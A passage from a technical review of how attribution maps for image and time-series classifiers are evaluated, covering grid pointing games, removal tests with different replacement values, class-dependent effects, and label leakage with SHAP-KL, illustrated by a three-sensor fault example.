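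Low and high scores can thus both be undeserved. Binder and colleagues point out that if the early layers don't respond to a pixel, no classifier built on those layers can respond to it either. Faithful maps must therefore all mark that pixel as irrelevant. The outputs for two classes share every layer but the last, so their maps should match at many such pixels. In the earlier example where one sensor reads 4 under fault A and 8 under fault B, the two correct maps are identical, so the random numbers would score higher.

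*On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) describes a similar problem with satellite images, which often show several classes at once. If a class in the image influences the scores of both classes being compared, its region can dominate both maps. For instance, water might raise the scores of both "harbour" and "beach".

*Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) uses the Random Logit test only to check whether maps depend on the class. This is sensible as long as a separate test measures whether the maps are faithful to the network. The separate test matters most for methods designed to make maps differ between classes, such as CASE, whose creators also measured the effect of removing the marked pixels.

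### Several images in one picture

Grid tests check where the map moves when the class changes. In the grid pointing game described earlier, the score is the share of positive attribution that falls on the explained class's image:

$$L_i = \frac{\text{positive attribution in cell } i}{\text{positive attribution in the whole grid}}$$

In a two-by-two grid of images, a perfect map scores 1 and a uniform map scores 0.25. A map of random numbers also scores about 0.25, so this test rules out noise that passes a similarity test.

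Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, built their grids from ImageNet photographs that the network had classified with a confidence of at least 0.99, so each photograph should contain strong evidence for its own class and little for the others. But the network processes the whole grid, and any cell can affect any logit. In one of their grids, two cells show different breeds of dog, and the second dog raises the logit of the first dog's breed. A map that marks both dogs loses points although it describes that logit correctly. Gairola and colleagues showed, using two equivalent final layers, that the score also depends on the part common to all the logits.

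Rao and colleagues therefore altered the network so that some images could not affect the score being explained. In their DiFull setting, each of the four images in the grid passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classification head, the final part that turns features into class scores. Only one image is connected to the head being explained, so any credit given to the other three is an error. The top-left and bottom-right cells show two images of the same class, which tests whether a method also highlights an image that looks like the class but could not have affected the output. A milder setting, DiPart, keeps the separate heads but lets the convolutions reach across the borders between cells.

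The experiments used 2,000 maps per method in each setting, computed with the networks VGG11 and ResNet18. The table summarises each method's results at the layer where people normally apply it.

| Method | Ordinary grid | Disconnected cells (DiFull) |
|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient, integrated gradients | Poor | Nearly perfect |
| Guided backpropagation | Poor | Nearly perfect |
| Grad-CAM | Good | Worse, since it marks both images of the class |
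| RISE | Poor | Poor |

Grad-CAM fails because it averages gradients over the whole grid. Suppose a channel has the value 10 on both dogs and 0 elsewhere, and the explained output depends only on the top-left dog, where the gradient is 1. The average gradient over the four cells is 0.25, so each dog gets 2.5 and the score is 0.5. Multiplying each cell by its own gradient would give 10 and 0, for a score of 1. This averaging does no harm in many ordinary networks, because they also average the last feature maps over the image, which makes the gradient equal in every cell. It matters in networks that treat positions differently, such as one that has learned to rely on a fixed part of the image.

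Guided backpropagation does well on DiFull, which shows how little DiFull tests class dependence. No signal can travel back to a disconnected cell, so gradient-based methods pass automatically, even if they would draw the same map for every class within the connected cell. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023), which extends the evaluation to more networks, calls a good score necessary but not sufficient. Neither setting can show whether the highlighting inside the right cell is correct.

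### Comparing methods at the same layer

Grad-CAM scores far better than integrated gradients on the ordinary grid, but it usually explains only the part of the network after the last convolutional layer, while integrated gradients go back to the pixels. Rao and colleagues therefore applied every method at the input, at a middle layer and at the last convolutional layer. Integrated gradients and input times gradient located the right image about as well as Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer, and Grad-CAM located it very poorly at the input. The extension found the same trends on seven networks.

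Much of the remaining difference is noise. On VGG11, blurring the pixel map of integrated gradients with a kernel 257 pixels wide raised its score above that of Grad-CAM at the last layer. The rank correlation between the two methods' scores on individual grids rose from 0.34 to 0.80. Each cell in these grids is 224 pixels wide, so a map blurred this much shows little more than which cell gets the credit. Blurring input times gradient also helped on VGG11, but not on ResNet18 or on a VGG11 with batch normalisation, which re-centres and rescales the activations. Rao and colleagues think this re-centring scrambles the signs of the contributions.

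In the extension, the best method at all depths was a version of LRP that passes on only positive relevance in nearly all the convolutional layers. This is surprising, because Sixt and colleagues proved that such rules make the maps of different classes converge. Rao and colleagues varied a parameter $\gamma$ that controls how strongly LRP favours positive contributions, and the pixel maps located the right image well only when $\gamma$ was above 0.01. They attribute this to a positive rule preserving the signs from the last layer, so that the pixel map keeps that layer's good localisation.

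The two findings are compatible because maps with the same details can still differ in how bright each region is, and the grid game measures only that brightness. LRP's high scores therefore have the same limitation as Walter and colleagues' gains for guided backpropagation.

### Removing the marked features

Removal tests, such as the patch-covering tests described earlier, measure whether the marked features affect the output. A common version replaces features step by step, once starting with the highest-scoring and once with the lowest-scoring, and compares the probabilities of the explained class:

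$$DS = \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\big(P_i^{\text{lowest first}} - P_i^{\text{highest first}}\big)$$

$P_i$ is the probability after $i$ steps. The degradation score $DS$ is positive if removing the highest-scoring features does more damage, and about zero for a random map.

The result depends on the replacement value, because that value can itself be evidence for a class. In the three-fault example, zero is a normal reading and 4 is typical of a fault. The table shows the probability of the explained class after replacing one sensor's reading.

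| Explained class and reading | Original | Sensor 1 set to 0 | Sensor 2 set to 0 | Sensor 1 set to 4 | Sensor 2 set to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault 1 at $(4,0,0)$ | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 0.9997 | 0.9997 | 0.50 |
| Normal at $(0,0,0)$ | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

When the replacement value is zero, only sensor 1 appears to matter for fault 1, and no sensor appears to matter for normal operation, so every map of normal operation, good or bad, would get a degradation score of zero. When the replacement value is 4, sensor 2 appears to matter for fault 1 and sensor 1 does not. Both results are correct because each test compares the reading with a different alternative.

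In *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) trained two kinds of network on four standard datasets of real time series and computed maps with five attribution methods. They then replaced up to half of each series with zeros, noise, local averages or other values, and found that the effect differed greatly between classes. On the FordB dataset, zeros, noise and local averages had little effect on one class but a strong effect on the other.

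They propose subtracting from the average score a penalty equal to half the difference between the two classes' scores. With two classes of equal size, the result is the lower of the two scores, so readers can also calculate the higher one from their tables. The figures below are for occlusion maps of the network InceptionTime.

| Dataset | Replacement | Average score | Worse class | Better class |
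|---|---|---|---|---|
| FordA | Zero | 0.205 | −0.001 | 0.411 |
| FordB | Zero | 0.103 | 0.015 | 0.191 |
| Wafer | Zero | 0.278 | 0.016 | 0.540 |
| Wafer | Noise | −0.204 | −0.419 | 0.011 |

Good average scores come almost entirely from one class. On Wafer, the same maps score well on average when features are replaced with zeros, but worse than random when they are replaced with noise. A researcher who reported only one of these averages could judge the method good or bad, depending on the replacement.

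Baer and colleagues suspect that the networks associate certain values with certain classes, as in the three-fault example. Alternatively, the network may detect one class and predict the other by default, as Schaaf and colleagues concluded about their cat and dog classifiers. The penalty reveals the imbalance but not whether it comes from the maps, the network or the replacement value. It is more informative to report each class separately and try several replacement values, including some that push the prediction towards different classes.

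To find out whether the maps themselves were worse for one class, the same group generated series with a distinguishing feature at a known location. In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025), each series is noise plus one shape, such as a pulse or a sine wave, at a random position. The two classes differ only in the height or length of the shape. The maps located the shape better for the class with the higher or longer shape in seven of eight datasets, but the removal test favoured the other class in six of eight. For occlusion maps of a ResNet trained on sine waves of different heights, the location scores were 0.31 for the low wave and 0.68 for the high one. When the removed values were replaced with zeros, the degradation scores were 0.56 for the low wave and 0.23 for the high one. Across datasets and classes,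 the average rank correlation between the two measures ranged only from −0.18 to 0.29.

Removal tests may still be right about the network despite this disagreement. Baer and colleagues acknowledge that a network may recognise a long shape from its edges alone, in which case a faithful map should not cover the whole shape. But their result does show that a removal score can't replace knowing where the evidence is.

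Researchers also test the removal tests themselves. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) prefers tests that rate real attribution methods well above a random choice of pixels. That is a reasonable minimum, but a map that marks the same main object whichever class it explains would also beat random pixels. Iwana and colleagues' test on the second most likely class checks class-specificity better.

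### Maps that make their class look too likely

A map that depends strongly on the chosen class carries the opposite risk. Suppose the sensors in the three-fault example read $(4,4,0)$, so faults 1 and 2 are equally likely. An engineer asks for the map of fault 1 and looks only at its highest-ranked sensor. The table shows the fault probabilities given only the sensors shown.

| Sensors shown | Fault 1 | Fault 2 |
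|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sensor 1, the highest in the map of fault 1 | 0.999 | 0.0003 |
| Sensor 2, the highest in the map of fault 2 | 0.0003 | 0.999 |

Each map puts the evidence for the other class at the bottom or leaves it out, so its own class looks almost certain. A contrastive map can make this worse. The scores for fault 1 over fault 2 are $(16,-16,0)$, which ranks sensor 2 last. Even an engineer who looked at the top two sensors, 1 and 3, would conclude that fault 1 had a probability of 0.999.

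Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, call this label leakage, because the choice of features reveals the class the user asked about. They describe a hospital note containing the words "denies chest pain". The full note might give the patient a 55% chance of readmission, but a map for "readmitted" that omits "denies" could make the chance look like 80%.

The risk is greatest when the map explains the true label, as it does in many evaluations. The map then depends on information that the input alone does not contain, and its top features can predict the label better than the whole input does. Explaining the predicted class avoids this on average, since the prediction is computed from the input, but it can still mislead in individual cases. Jethani and colleagues construct an example with two binary features in which class 1 is certain if $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0$, and has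 a probability of 0.5 otherwise. When both features are 1, a map for class 1 that shows only $x_1$ raises the apparent probability from 0.5 to 0.75. When $x_1$ is 1 and $x_2$ is 0, the same map lowers it from 1 to 0.75.

To look for leakage in practice, they trained a separate network to predict the label from inputs with random parts hidden, then showed it only the top-scoring features of each map. They tested electrocardiograms, retinal photographs and hospital discharge summaries. On all three datasets, when the maps were for the true label, many methods that explain a chosen class led the network to predict better from some of the features than from all of them. Error in the separate network could explain part of this improvement, but the improvement was much smaller for methods that cannot leak on average, so leakage is the more likely explanation for most of it.

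Hiding random parts during training matters because a network trained on the maps' own selections could learn to infer the class from which parts are visible. If a map always keeps sensor 1 for fault 1 and sensor 2 for fault 2, the network can identify the fault from which sensor is visible, regardless of the sensor's reading. *Hide&Seek* (2026) shows that when one network selects the features and another learns with it to predict from them, this can happen in more situations than earlier work had identified.

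### Explaining the whole distribution

Jethani and colleagues propose scoring features by how well they reproduce the probabilities of all the classes. Their method SHAP-KL computes Shapley values with this target score for a set of features $T$:

$$v(T) = -\sum_c P(c\mid x)\,\log\frac{P(c\mid x)}{P(c\mid x_T)}$$

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the features in $T$ give the same probabilities as the full input. At $(4,4,0)$, SHAP-KL gives the three sensors scores of about 0.30, 0.30 and 0.10. Sensors 1 and 2 now rank equally, as they should if the engineer wants to know why the diagnosis is uncertain.

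However, an engineer who looks at only one of these two sensors is misled as badly as before. Showing sensor 1 alone gives a divergence of 3.3, which is worse than the 0.7 from showing nothing. Jethani and colleagues acknowledge that no single ranking is guaranteed to give the best set of every size. The guarantee against leakage holds only on average over inputs.

One test compares methods by the average log-likelihood of the true label as more of the top features become visible. Values closer to zero are better. The fairest comparison is between versions of the same method that differ in whether they explain the predicted class or the whole distribution. FastSHAP trains a network to estimate Shapley values directly.

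| Data | SHAP, predicted class | SHAP-KL | FastSHAP, predicted class | FastSHAP-KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrocardiograms | −0.095 | −0.073 | −0.088 | −0.075 |
| Retina | −1.623 | −1.596 | −1.851 | −1.400 |
| Discharge summaries | −0.614 | −0.618 | −0.627 | −0.634 |

The SHAP column uses the version that handles missing features with the separately trained network, as SHAP-KL does. Explaining the whole distribution helped on the first two datasets but not on the discharge summaries. On the retina images, however, the confidence intervals of SHAP and SHAP-KL overlap. The measure also favours explaining the whole distribution by design, because Jethani and colleagues prove that, without access to the true label, a map must take the whole distribution into account to get the best possible score.

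A defender of class-specific maps can reply that they serve a different purpose. The SHAP-KL scores at $(4,4,0)$ show that sensors 1 and 2 matter, but not which fault each one supports, so they cannot explain why the classifier might choose fault 1 rather than fault 2. Jethani and colleagues accept that maps for a fixed class are useful when the user cares about that class, as when a chemist wants to know which parts of a molecule make it likely to stop bacteria from growing. They leave open how best to evaluate such maps.

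Leakage also depends on how people use the map. It occurs when a reader treats the top features as a summary of all the evidence, and it is much less likely if the display keeps the negative scores and states the probability. Jethani and colleagues object that users would have to check every class's map to avoid being misled, which is too much to expect. This is a serious problem when there are a thousand classes and no stated foil, but one signed map is enough to compare a class with a named foil. At $(4,4,0)$, the scores $(16,-16,0)$ show that the evidence for fault 1 is as strong as the evidence for fault 2.
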